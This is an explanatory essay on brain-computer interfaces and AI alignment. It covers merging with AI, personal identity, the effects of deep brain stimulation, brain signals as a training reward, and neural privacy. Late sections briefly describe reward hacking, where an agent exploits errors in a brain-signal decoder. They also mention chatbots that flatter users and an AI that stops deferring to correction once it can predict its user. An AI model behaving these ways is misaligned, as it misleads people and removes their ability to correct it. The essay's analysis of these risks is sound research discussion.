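The balance could still tip towards safety without such a rule if building stronger AI depends mainly on computing hardware, while alignment depends mainly on careful thought. niplav suggests that wisdom may be what is missing instead. Many of the people building AI are already very intelligent, so more intelligence may not make them stop and reconsider. But it might if they only need more time and attention to work through the arguments about risk.

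By the end of his post, he valued BCI research for alignment about 1.5 times as highly as before, a figure he said he hadn't thought about much. He still expected more from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, because it would help in many scenarios and there is room for far more work on it.

### Growing the machine part from the person

All these proposals join a person to an AI that someone else has trained. Engineers could instead start with artificial tissue or hardware that has no goals and let it develop alongside the brain. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy considered such extensions in a 2015 survey, which is quoted in the comments on niplav's post. If the added part has the brain's own architecture and integrates gradually, the person might stay roughly human-like and keep their original values, but programs very unlike a brain might change those values.

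Serruya's paper is the most concrete recent design for such a connection. It starts from a surgeon, Dr. G., whose stroke destroyed much of the tissue he used for language. The proposed system, called the Auxilium, would run in a continuous loop:

brain activity → recording → external module → stimulation → new brain activity

The paper sorts the possible modules into five classes:

1. A relay passes signals unchanged from one part of the brain to another.
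2. A fixed rule always gives the same output for the same input.
3. A program with memory also takes account of what came before.
4. An adaptive program changes its own settings as the person uses it.
5. A system with activity of its own, such as lab-grown neural tissue, keeps going even without input.

Large language models fall into the third class, because their weights don't change while people use them. A person linked to such a model could change its task, as they could with a typed prompt, but the link wouldn't change what the model learned in training. To take on a person's goals through the link, a module would have to learn during use, like those in the fourth class and perhaps living tissue in the fifth.

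Interfaces already involve some learning of this kind. *Neural computations for brain machine interface applications* (Kang, Khorasani and colleagues, 2023) describes the user and the decoder as two learners that must adapt to each other, and treats this as a form of value alignment. It cites a mathematical model in which errors are lowest when both adapt and the user gets clear feedback. But a decoder's only objective is to work out what the user means, so we can learn little from its success about an AI that starts with other objectives.

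Serruya suggests testing the modules in people with epilepsy who already have electrodes in their brains for treatment. In one proposed experiment, they would play Ms. Pac-Man while different modules cued them to move up, down, left or right by stimulating the brain. Researchers would match the modules' delays and data rates, so that any difference came from the module itself. They would then look for signs that a module had become part of how the person thinks:

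- Does the skill carry over to related tasks without the module?
- Does using the module interfere with other tasks, as it would if they shared the same mental resources?
- Does its activity follow the brain's when the person isn't using it?
- What happens to the person's performance when researchers disturb it?

None of these would settle the matter, because Serruya knows of no property that reliably separates a tool from a part of the person. The important measure is whether patients do better at everyday tasks they care about.

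This design partly answers the complaint that "merging" is underspecified, at least for the machinery. But it is meant for treating strokes, and none of the proposed tests measures goals. Researchers could test for shared goals by rewarding a module for something the patient didn't want and seeing whether the pair ended up pursuing the module's aim or the patient's.

An AI would probably take a long time to come to share a person's goals this way. Serruya expects that the module would need to experience the world together with the brain for a long time, including through sleep. An extension that developed alongside a person would have the best chance of sharing that person's goals, but it would start with none of the abilities that make people want to merge with AI.

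### Competing with AI that works alone

A pair that shared the woman's goals would still have to compete with AIs working alone. Suppose the AI takes one minute to make each purchase and she takes ten to check it. The pair needs 11 minutes, and a rival's AI needs one. If merging makes her checks ten times as fast, the pair needs two minutes. If AI then becomes ten times as fast, the pair needs 1.1 minutes and the rival needs 0.1, so the pair again takes 11 times as long.

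Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Hugo de Garis, who argued that the electronic part of a brain-computer hybrid could be so much more powerful than the brain that the result would hardly differ from a pure AI. They also note that even Kurzweil accepted in 2001 that connecting brains to computers would let people keep pace for only a couple more decades.

Competition would then displace people even if no AI turned against them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments have served people reasonably well partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Companies that insist on strict human oversight would probably lose to those that don't. As AI took over more of the work, institutions would have less reason to look after people.

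The paper adds that this can happen "even while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals". So even if everyone merged with a perfectly loyal AI, the world would not be safe by default. The woman and a rival could each have a faithful AI, and they might still drop checks that both wanted to keep because each feared the other would drop them first.

Kulveit and colleagues make their argument without measurements comparing merged people with AI alone, though the software company that cut back on human code review is a small example of the same pressure. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people still had something to add, AI alone might not replace merged pairs.

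People might add tacit knowledge, the skills and judgments they use but can't put into words. Hyperdimensional suggests that merging more closely could let AI use this knowledge, making the pair more capable than either alone. The advantage would last only if the AI couldn't learn the same things from brain recordings and then work without the person.

Some advocates treat competition as a reason to merge. At the 2026 TED conference, D. Scott Phoenix told the audience that a colleague would get a brain chip first and that "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with", according to an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026). He may be right about competition between people with chips and people without them, but an employer could also choose an AI that works without a person.

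Governments could reserve some decisions for people by law. Kulveit and colleagues propose this but expect it to work mostly as a stopgap, because the more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it. Countries that gave up the economic benefits could also fall behind those that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues also propose developing AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and can keep up with the competition. A delegate would do much of what merging is supposed to do, without surgery, but only if someone had already aligned it with the person it represented.

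## Would the merged person still be the same person, with the same values?

Merging is meant to protect people, so it matters whether the person survives the process. Even an AI that shared all of someone's goals couldn't guarantee this. The person might not survive as their brain functions moved to a machine, or they might survive but stop caring about what they had wanted to protect.

### Three accounts of staying the same person

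Identical twins can share every habit and opinion and still be two people. Similarly, a later person could be exactly like an earlier one without being the same person. Philosophers disagree about what else is required to be the same person.

In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines a man, Dave, whose surgeons replace 1% of his brain each month with a silicon circuit that does exactly what the old tissue did. After 100 months, Dave's whole brain is silicon. Throughout, he behaves just as he would have without the surgery.

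Some philosophers think a person lasts only as long as their living body, or at least their living brain. If they are right, Dave survives the early operations, as people survive small strokes, but is dead by month 100, though it is hard to say in which month he died.

Others think a person survives as long as their mental life continues, with each stage's memories, beliefs and intentions developing from the stage before. On this view, silicon does not in itself prevent survival, and Dave survives if he is still conscious. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of this kind and 17% a biological one.

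Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters is the strength of the psychological links between earlier and later selves, which comes in degrees. An adult shares many memories and aims with the person they were last week and few with the child they were at five. If Dave's circuits preserve all these links, he loses nothing that matters. If each operation broke 1% of the remaining links to the original Dave, about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) would be left after 100 operations. Parfit held that once we know how much of the connection remains, there is no further question about whether Dave "really" survived.

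| Account | The circuits copy the old tissue exactly | The circuits also change how Dave thinks |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily continuity | He dies at some point | He dies at some point |
| Psychological continuity | He survives | He survives if each stage grows out of the one before |
| Parfit's degrees | Everything that matters survives | Less of him survives with each change |

### Chalmers's argument for slow replacement

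Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing 1% of Dave's brain each month. He argues that Dave after one month is still Dave, because changing 1% of a brain doesn't seem enough to end a person. The same reasoning applies to every later month, so Dave after 100 months is still Dave. Anyone who disagrees has to say that one of the operations killed him. But surgeons could divide that operation into smaller ones, until the critic had to claim that replacing a single neuron can kill someone.

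A critic can answer that small steps often add up to a large difference, as when a wall goes from red to blue through a thousand shades, each indistinguishable from the next. Perhaps Dave dies gradually in the same way. Chalmers replies that brains replace their own matter over the years, so by this reasoning ordinary life would gradually kill everyone too. This reply is weaker against someone who thinks survival depends on the living body, because a brain that renews itself stays alive throughout, while Dave's does not.

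Chalmers also asks what would happen to Dave's consciousness. If it vanished suddenly, one tiny part must have made the whole difference. If it faded, Dave might lose all experience of colour while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed, because the circuits would produce the same words as before. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe and concludes that Dave stays conscious. But Dave's report is not evidence either way, since he would say the same thing in every case.

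Copying a brain all at once is more troubling. If a scan left the original Dave alive alongside the copy, most people would say that the original was Dave. It is then unclear why destroying the original would turn the copy into him. *Uploads, Faxes, and You* (Goldwater, 2021) argues that a person could move to a computer only if a mind were abstract, like a text that can exist in many copies, and that the leading theories of identity rule this out. Chalmers would hesitate before a destructive upload, but he is "reasonably confident" that people could survive a gradual one.

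Chalmers's main argument covers only circuits that do exactly what the parts they replace did, but people who want to keep up with AI want their brains to do more. He thinks a person could also survive enhancement if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at each stage. The case for this is weaker, because the final mind might work quite differently from the original.

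### Is a notebook already part of the mind?

Chalmers has also argued, with Andy Clark, that minds already extend beyond the brain. Their 1998 paper "The Extended Mind" compares two people on their way to a museum. Inga remembers the address, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was there even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. He always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what is written in it. They suggest, less firmly, that he must also have consciously accepted the information in the past.

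A phone comes close to meeting the first three conditions, and an implant could easily meet them. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* treats permanent brain implants as prime candidates for being part of someone's mind. If that is right, adding a machine to a mind need not end the person, since people have done something similar with paper for centuries.

The comparison is less reassuring about AI. Otto's notebook holds only what he wrote in it, but an AI would supply opinions he had never considered. Those opinions would not meet the condition that he accepted them in the past.

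### Schneider's argument against merging

In *The Future of the Mind*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2019) questions whether people should merge with AI to keep up with it. She imagines someone who gets a memory chip, adds another years later that connects them to the internet, and then keeps adding enhancements, and she asks, "At what point will you even be you?"

Her essay *Should You Merge With A.I.?* warns that an enhancement might remove one of a person's essential properties, without which they would stop existing. Nobody knows for certain what those properties are. So someone who buys superintelligence may be replaced by a different person, and choosing this knowingly would be "tantamount to suicide".

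This argument is about risk and doesn't show that merging would kill anyone. Schneider told the technology site TNW (2019) that replacing parts of the brain with a few chips "wouldn't have a dire impact", but that any cutoff for how much is safe to replace, whether 15% or 75%, seems arbitrary. Her warning therefore applies most strongly to plans like McConaghy's, which eventually leave no biological part. It hardly applies to an interface that only speeds up commands to a computer, because that replaces none of the brain.

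*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* raises another problem for people who hope to survive by merging with AI. They usually argue that a person is just a pattern of psychological or physical features, which could continue in new hardware. But Parfit thought that if this is all a person is, personal survival matters less than people suppose. If they are right about what a person is, they could survive merging, but they would have less reason to want to. Someone whose main aim is to keep human values in charge can accept that, because they don't need the original person to survive as long as the successor wants the same things.

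### Surviving but wanting something else

People often survive large changes in what they want. A new parent may lose interest in a career, for example, but no one thinks they have become a different person. So even if Chalmers is right about identity, a merged person could end up working against what they had hoped to protect.

Suppose a factory owner wants her suppliers to treat their workers decently, and the AI linked to her brain is entirely loyal. She learns that a supplier with poor conditions is the only employer in its town, so she decides to help the supplier improve instead of dropping it. This is an endorsed change, because she knows the reason for it and would probably have accepted that reason before she had the link.

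Drift involves no such decision. The AI can compare prices instantly, but finding out about working conditions still takes effort, so she looks into them a little less often. If she gives them 1% less weight each month, after 100 months they have 37% of the weight she started with. If she only compares herself with the month before, she never sees a difference of more than 1%.

Her approval at the end would be poor evidence that the change was good, since drift would also have altered the standards she judges it by. Suppose 95 in 100 people would be pleased with themselves after a change they had good reasons for, and 90 in 100 after drift. If both kinds of change were equally likely beforehand, hearing that she is pleased raises the chance that she had good reasons for hers from 50% to only about 51%.

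The person before the change isn't an ideal judge either. The legal scholars Yue Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, point out that people can't know what living with an implant is like until they have one. The factory owner might have dreaded a change that she would later welcome with good reason.

### What brain stimulation has done to patients

Deep brain stimulation provides the clearest evidence that a device can alter what someone wants. The bioethicist Frederic Gilbert described one of the most dramatic cases, from 1999, in his 2025 talk *The psychological impacts of implantable brain-computer interfaces on human agency and autonomy*. During stimulation, a woman with Parkinson's disease began to cry and said she no longer wished to live. Asked why, she said everything was useless and she was disgusted with life. The depression lifted less than 90 seconds after doctors stopped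 the current, and she was soon joking and pulling the examiner's tie. She was alert throughout, yet she explained a mood caused by the electrode as a judgment about her life.

Lasting changes are harder to measure. Some Parkinson's patients became hypersexual after deep brain stimulation and others became more apathetic, as Pugh (2020) notes in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*. Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues interviewed 17 patients for *I Miss Being Me*. Those who had felt more alienated by their illness before surgery felt more estranged from themselves afterwards, according to Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017) in *Embodiment and Estrangement*.

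Researchers dispute how common such changes are and whether the stimulation causes them. Parkinson's disease itself affects mood and motivation, as do the drugs for it, which doctors often reduce after surgery. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, list the lack of randomised trials among the weaknesses of the evidence. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, doubt that even the trials Gilbert's group called for could show whether stimulation directly causes the changes.

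The debate also has little data behind it. Of the 77 texts in a 2025 review, *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, 65 were literature reviews, commentaries and similar papers, ten were interview studies, and only two had original quantitative data. Another 2025 review, *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders*, describes the changes as "not the norm" and usually mild and temporary.

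The count also depends on what is considered a change. For people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, a change in how they think and behave may be part of the recovery, according to *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder*. Those patients endorse the change and, unlike the factory owner, sought it.

### Losing a device that had become part of the self

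Rita Leggett had to give up her epilepsy implant when its maker ran out of money. The device never stimulated her brain and only warned her of seizures in time to take a drug. She had about three seizures a month before the operation and none during the two-year trial, according to the Miami Herald's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life*. With the implant, she could drive and see people. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, a magazine profile, describes her as feeling like an entirely new person. Accurate warnings and a working drug were enough to make her feel this way, so software without an implant might have the same effect.

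*How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) follows one participant for six years and reports lasting trauma after surgeons removed her implant. Her seizures returned, and she grieved for something that "was a part of me".

Other people in the trial reacted differently. Gilbert and Cook's group interviewed six of the 15 participants, and four said the device had made them more confident. One ignored its signals. Another had pretended for years that she didn't have epilepsy. The device's constant beeping made her feel permanently ill and out of control, and she became depressed.

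The most enthusiastic participant, whose words match Leggett's almost exactly, said that with the device "nothing could stop me". The researchers consider this a possible sign of a distorted view of one's own abilities. They add that people can become estranged from themselves without noticing, and that interviews alone can't detect this.

### Does decoded output feel like one's own?

For *What is it like to use a BCI?* (2020), Kögel, Jox and Friedrich interviewed nine people who had tried BCIs for medical reasons. The eight who got one to work felt they were the ones acting, mainly because the output matched what they had intended. One man estimated that his commands worked 95% of the time and said it was still him acting in the other 5%. Several blamed their own poor concentration for errors that may have come from the machine.

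Users feel less in control when a device's actions match their intentions less closely. In *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces*, all seven users of an EEG headset felt only partial or low control, and one wasn't sure whether the computer had sometimes acted instead. A paralysed participant in a trial that Gilbert described in 2025 found it jarring when the system moved without a command, and wondered, "Did I think that?"

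People seem to judge whether an action is theirs largely by whether it turned out as they wanted. This test becomes unreliable when a machine is good at guessing what they want. Maslen and Rainey (2020), in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, point out that the language models in speech decoders shape the output in ways the user doesn't control. As those guesses improve, users will probably feel more strongly that the sentences are their own, even if the model is contributing more.

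### Safeguards and what they depend on

| Safeguard | How it could help | It works only if |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | People can undo a change they regret | Removal restores the earlier person, and someone still wants it |
| Slow steps | People can adapt and stop early | Someone compares each stage with the starting point |
| Outside checks | Family or doctors notice what the person misses | They knew the person well and can tell growth from drift |
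| Prior commitments | The earlier self sets limits in advance | The earlier self understood enough to bind the later one |

Reversibility helped the woman in 1999, whose despair ended when the current stopped, but it hurt Leggett, who lost a life she had built around her device. The paralysed participant in Gilbert's talk expected losing the implant to be much like the trauma that followed the original spinal cord injury.

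Chalmers's best reason to think that the person survives is that the change is gradual, but gradual change also makes drift in the person's values hard to notice. A written record of what the person valued at the start would help, as long as someone else reads it too.

Researchers interviewed for *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* worried about patients who don't recognise that their mental state is harming them. An outsider may notice the harm, but if most of the people around someone had merged as well, they might have changed in the same way.

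A prior commitment is sometimes called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Zhao and Lin argue that an earlier agreement to have an implant removed shouldn't automatically override a competent person's current wish to keep it. They propose repeated consent, continuing ethical review, and treating withdrawal from a study as separate from removal of the device.

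This protects patients like Leggett, but it gives the final say to the later self, whose judgment is in doubt if values have drifted. A narrower commitment might avoid some of the conflict. The factory owner could agree in advance only to a pause, during which people she trusts compare her recent choices with what she wrote before the link. This would work only if she could manage without the device for that long.

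## Can signals from the brain and body help train AI to respect human values?

A brain-computer interface might help with alignment even if nobody merges with an AI. An AI could learn more about what people want from recordings of their brains or bodies than from their words and clicks.

### Long's three proposals

Robert Long's 2021 post *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* describes three ways that brain data could help train AI to respect human values. Most of them came out of conversations with Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher.

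One proposal builds on imitation. In a method called imitative amplification, a model learns to answer questions as a person would if that person could hand parts of each question to copies of the model. Engineers repeat the process, so the model keeps learning from a more capable team. But a model can copy someone's answers while reaching them in an inhuman way, and then fail on an unfamiliar question. With an interface, the model would have to predict the person's brain signals as well as their words:

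loss = error on the words + λ × error on the brain signals

Here λ sets how much the signals count. If the signals reflect how the person reached the answer, training would penalize a model that reached it differently. Engineers could instead feed the brain signals to the model and have it imitate only the words, but Hubinger thought this would fit awkwardly with how they usually train models.

Another proposal is to use brain recordings to measure approval in more detail. In a safety method called debate, two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner, which gives one bit of information. A rating from 1 to 10 gives up to 3.3 bits. A commenter on Long's post suggested that a recording might show how someone reacted on 15 scales at once, such as how gross, funny or exciting they found an answer. That would give up to 50 bits if the scales were independent. Few people could work out 15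 such ratings by introspection. The commenter also warned that several of the relevant brain areas are deep in the brain and so hard to record.

The third proposal is value learning, in which an AI infers what people want from what they do. But many sets of values can fit the same behaviour. Suppose the factory owner picks a supplier that is both the cheapest and the kindest to its workers. Her choice doesn't show whether she cares only about price or also about the workers. A strong brain response to the report on working conditions might rule out the first possibility, if researchers knew what the response meant. Long found it hard to say more without a detailed account of how brains represent value.

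### Error signals as a reward

When people notice a mistake, whether their own or a machine's, EEG shows a characteristic voltage change, called an error-related potential, within a fraction of a second. Researchers have used this signal in reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Learning is slow if the reward comes only at the end of a task, but the error signal can provide feedback on each step.

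Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, recorded the brain activity of five people while they watched an AI agent play three simple grid games. Given one right move and one wrong move, an EEG decoder scored the wrong one as more error-like 89% of the time in a maze game, 83% in an egg-catching game and 77% in a cursor-steering game. A decoder trained on the egg game reached 81% in the maze. This is useful because researchers can train a decoder only where they already know which moves are wrong.

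The simplest way to use the signal is to subtract reward whenever the decoder detects an error, but someone then has to watch every move, about 2,070 of them in the maze. The team cut this to about 506 by recording people's reactions to 20 sample games beforehand. They assumed that the observer would choose action a in situation s with probability

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s)) / α)

Q(s,a) is how good the observer thinks the move is, V(s) makes the probabilities add up to one, and α sets how often the observer would accept a second-best move. The team fitted Q so that the model assigned low probability to moves that drew an error signal. Because the model is probabilistic, a few wrongly decoded reactions do limited damage. Training was 2.25 times as fast as without brain signals.

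The agent's final goal came from the game's own score, though, not from the brain signal. The team multiplied the brain-based reward by 3e^(−n/80), where n is the number of games played so far. The multiplier is 3 at the start and about 0.07 after 300 games, so by then the agent was learning almost entirely from the game's score. A programmer can write down a correct score for a maze, but nobody can write one for human values.

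Xu and colleagues also asked online workers to judge the agent's moves by pressing keys. With 1.5 seconds between moves, the workers who kept up caught 53% of the wrong moves, compared with 73% for the EEG decoder. They correctly identified 74% of the right moves, compared with 70% for the decoder. With half a second between moves, the workers caught 22% of the wrong moves. The workers and the EEG participants were different people in different settings, but a brain signal plausibly helps when people have no time to respond. The decoder was better at detecting wrong moves (77%) than failures to move (72%), so harm from neglect may be harder to detect than harm from action.

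Harder tasks have given weaker results. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) added decoded error signals to the reward for a robot-manipulation task and varied how much they counted:

| Weight on the brain signal | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.4 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 14% |

The spread around each figure was larger than the figure itself, so the gain from 22% to 37% could be luck. At the highest weight, the agent did worse than with no brain signal.

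Error signals also arrive too late to prevent a crash. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) describes a way around this for self-driving cars. Researchers record people's EEG responses to driving scenes, train a model to predict the response from the image alone, and make the prediction part of the reward, so nobody has to wear an EEG cap while the car learns.

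### Pulse, pupils and skin

The rest of the body also reacts to events, and its signals are cheaper to record than the brain's. In 2019 Daniel McDuff and Ashish Kapoor recorded the pulse of people driving in a simulator, trained a network to predict it from the view of the road, and used the prediction as a reward to train a simulated car. The car learned faster and crashed less during training. Other groups have used facial expressions or models of where people look.

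These signals are ambiguous. Pupils widen in dim light as well as with effort or excitement, and people sweat from both fear and delight. A recording therefore shows how strongly someone is reacting but not whether they approve. This hardly matters when training an AI to avoid crashes, since a racing pulse at the wheel usually means danger, but it matters a great deal when judging an AI's answer to a moral question.

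### Training models to predict the brain

Researchers have come closest to Long's imitation proposal with speech models. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) used fMRI recordings of eight people who each heard 6.4 hours of stories. They added a layer to each of three speech models to predict activity in the brain's language and hearing regions, then adjusted the models to reduce the prediction error.

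Two of the three models became about 30% better at predicting activity in the language regions. The third, Whisper, showed no significant gain there, but all three came to rely less on the sounds of speech to make their predictions. They also improved at most other tasks, such as recognising words and types of sentence. Control models trained on shuffled scans didn't improve, so the gains came from the match between the story and the brain's response to it. At recognising emotion, however, one model got slightly better and two got slightly worse. That is discouraging for teaching values this way, although the test depends mostly on tone of voice, and the researchers hadn't trained the models on brain regions specific to emotion.

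Vision researchers have tried something similar to fix mistakes that no person would make. Changes to a photo of a chihuahua that are too small to see can make a standard image model label it a microwave. Animals' visual systems are much harder to fool, so several groups trained models partly to match recordings from mice or monkeys. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a long roadmap for using neuroscience to make AI safer, compare the results:

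| Recordings from | Test images | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 neurons, mouse visual cortex | With random noise | 13–23% |
| 188 neurons, monkey high-level visual cortex | Altered to fool the model | 10–21% |
| 102 neurons, monkey primary visual cortex | Altered to fool the model | 18–37% |
| 458 neurons, monkey primary visual cortex | Corrupted | 9% |

The groups mostly compared their models with ordinary ones, not with models trained on altered images, which is the standard defence. Mineault and colleagues therefore ran a simulation in which a robust network stood in for the brain. They trained student networks to copy its labels, and some also to copy its internal activity. In one test on altered images, the students that copied only labels got 45% right, and those that also copied the activity got 62%. Training directly on altered images gave 68%, and adding the activity raised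 that by at most one point. In a second simulation, the benefit shrank and then vanished as they added noise to the copied activity, and real brain recordings are noisy.

An AI that sees like a monkey is also far from sharing human values. In the most relevant experiment in the roadmap, researchers fine-tuned large language models on fMRI recordings of people making moral decisions and found no effect. Mineault and colleagues suspect the researchers had too little data.

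### What the roadmap recommends

Mineault and colleagues want to copy only the brain's useful properties, since people also wage war and favour their own group. They recommend testing whether training on existing fMRI recordings can improve large language models, then collecting new recordings while people make moral choices, cooperate and reason about other minds. Each participant could play absorbing games such as *Diplomacy* for at least ten hours, because the signal is so noisy. They also call for shared datasets, better non-invasive sensors and enough funding for the number of neurons recorded to double every two years instead of every five.

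Follow-up work has mostly tested whether brain-tuning carries over to new people and sensors. *BrainWavLM* (2025) found that tuning a speech model on some people's scans made it better at predicting other people's scans. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) combined several people's scans, which cut the data needed from each new person to a fifth. In *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026), tuning on fMRI also helped models predict recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface. That suggests the models learned something about the brain rather than about the scanner.

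This work still uses data from people listening to or reading stories, not making moral choices, and the datasets are small. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), which studies what happens when language models become less like the brain, uses scans of eight people reading one chapter of a Harry Potter book. Each person was scanned for about 40 minutes, yet the dataset is among the largest public ones by scan time per person.

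### From a signal to a value

To train a decoder for disgust, researchers have to know when people feel disgusted, so they ask them or show them pictures that disgust most people. Random errors in the answers average out with more data, but shared biases don't. If most people say they find their boss's jokes funny just to be polite, the decoder will learn to label politeness as amusement. Xu and colleagues avoided self-reports because they knew which moves were wrong, but moral questions have no agreed set of correct answers. A model trained only to predict raw signals doesn't need labels, but then nobody knows which of the signals matter.

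The brain may not hold values in a form that anyone could read out. Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that neuroscientists have too readily assumed that the brain scores every option on a common scale. People may instead learn directly what to do in each kind of situation. Mineault and colleagues do think brains have reward signals, but say these have many parts and change with age and circumstance. Water, for example, is rewarding only to someone who is thirsty.

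Some researchers hope to recover rewards from dopamine neurons, which respond to the difference between what an animal expected and what it got:

surprise = reward + γ × value expected next − value expected before

Here γ discounts future value. If the surprise is 3, the value expected before was 5, the value expected next is 7 and γ is 1, the reward must have been 1. But that calculation requires both expected values, and the neurons lie deep in the brain and carry mixed signals. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes would instead work out the innate drives behind human social instincts and build edited versions into AI, but researchers understand those drives poorly.

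Even a perfectly decoded reaction can differ from a person's considered judgment. A parent may flinch when a nurse vaccinates their child and still be glad it happened. An error signal appears only if the observer recognises an error, so a forged inspection report that fooled the factory owner would make her brain signals as misleading as her ratings.

A system trained on such a signal may learn to produce the signal rather than the behaviour it stands for. Suppose a model of drivers' alarm mistakenly predicts calm for one dangerous manoeuvre in a thousand. An agent that searched through a million dangerous manoeuvres would find about a thousand that earned full reward. Xu and colleagues tested their method against random decoding errors, but not against an agent that exploited them. Ratings have the same weakness, as shown by chatbots that flatter their users. People who suspect flattery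 can lower their rating, but they can't easily suppress an involuntary response.

More data about people doesn't automatically make AI safer, either. In one proposed design, an AI accepts correction because it is unsure what the person wants. A commenter on Long's post pointed out that such an AI would stop deferring once it could predict the person accurately. If it were subtly wrong about their values, the extra data would have removed the person's chance to correct it.

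### Cheaper ways to ask

Hubinger asked how much meaningful data someone would produce in 30 minutes with an interface, compared with typing. Mineault and colleagues' survey allows a rough answer. Their benchmark for neural recording is 10 bits a second, the estimated rate for typing and much other behaviour.

| Source | Bits per second | Bits in half an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking | 39 | 70,000 |
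| Typing | 10 | 18,000 |
| Intracortical speech decoder | 9–13 | 16,000–24,000 |
| fMRI, decoded text | 7 | 12,500 |
| EEG speller | 1.3 | 2,400 |
| Functional ultrasound | 0.09 | 160 |
| Near-infrared light | 0.08 | 140 |

These rates come from different tasks, and none measures information about values. Counted the same way, a 60-word written explanation conveys about 390 bits, nearly three times as much as half an hour of near-infrared recording. It can also include a reason, such as "I'd accept this price if the workers had a union", which no current decoder could extract from brain activity unless the person was trying to say it.

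Data about how people think that are cheaper to collect than brain scans have already improved AI models. One group asked people which two images in each set of three were most alike, trained a model on the answers and used it to label a much larger collection of images. Image models trained on those labels learned better from a few examples and performed better on unfamiliar images.

Mineault and colleagues think brain recordings are worth collecting only if they are cheaper per bit than behaviour or reveal something that behaviour can't. The second condition is more likely to hold, for instance with split-second driving reactions, or patients who can't speak or press a button. Their roadmap also mentions malice and insincerity, where the aim would be to detect a mismatch between what people do and what they feel. People have most reason to keep these states private, so getting consent would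 be harder than for ratings.

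## Who controls brain data, and could an interface be used to manipulate people?

Anyone who links their brain to a machine gives the company behind it recordings of their brain activity. If the device also stimulates the brain, the company can act on it too. Today's recordings reveal far less than "mind reading" suggests. Most of the new laws deal with recordings and hardly mention stimulation.

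### What recordings reveal

In *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, Sankaran and Chiong write that consumer headsets give a rough indication of how tired or focused someone is. Speech implants reveal much more, because they record from cells that carry language. According to the commentary *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy*, Sankaran and Chiong see a modest privacy risk in decoding deliberate attempts to speak and a much greater one in decoding meaning, which the brain processes whether or not someone wants to communicate.

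Attempts to speak can be hard to separate from private thought. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) recorded motor cortex activity in four people who could no longer speak clearly. Inner speech produced a weaker version of the same neural pattern as attempted speech. A decoder trained only on attempted speech could identify imagined words better than chance.

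The team also looked for inner speech that participants hadn't been asked to produce. One woman memorised sequences of three arrows, then moved a joystick in those directions. A program could tell the sequences apart from activity in her speech area, probably because she was silently repeating something like "up, right, up". It couldn't do this when she memorised the movements as a drawing. Two other participants counted coloured shapes, and the decoded numbers rose as they counted. But when participants thought about something like a favourite film quote, the decoder produced mostly gibberish. Nobody has yet decoded complete, intelligible sentences from free thought.

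The researchers tried two safeguards. For decoders of attempted speech, they labelled inner speech as silence during training. This worked on recordings, but they haven't tested it in live use. For decoders of inner speech, they added a password that kept the system locked until the user imagined the phrase "chitty chitty bang bang". With one participant, it was right in 79 of 80 trials (98.75%). That figure combines missed passwords with false alarms, so it doesn't show how often the lock would open by accident.

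Both safeguards control only what the decoder outputs. The electrodes still record the same signals, and anyone with the raw recordings could train another decoder that has no lock.

### Do people need new rights?

In 2017 the ethicist Marcello Ienca and the legal scholar Roberto Andorno proposed four new human rights:

- Cognitive liberty is the freedom to use neurotechnology or refuse it.
- Mental privacy protects information about the brain from people who have no permission to collect or share it.
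- Mental integrity protects people from harmful interference with their brain activity.
- Psychological continuity protects their personality from changes they haven't agreed to.

The same year, the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and colleagues, who called themselves the Morningside Group, warned in a *Nature* commentary that neurotechnology could give companies, hackers and governments "new ways to exploit and manipulate people", as Futurism's *Brain Hacking* reports. They wanted neural data to stay private unless a person actively chose to share it, and strict limits on its sale.

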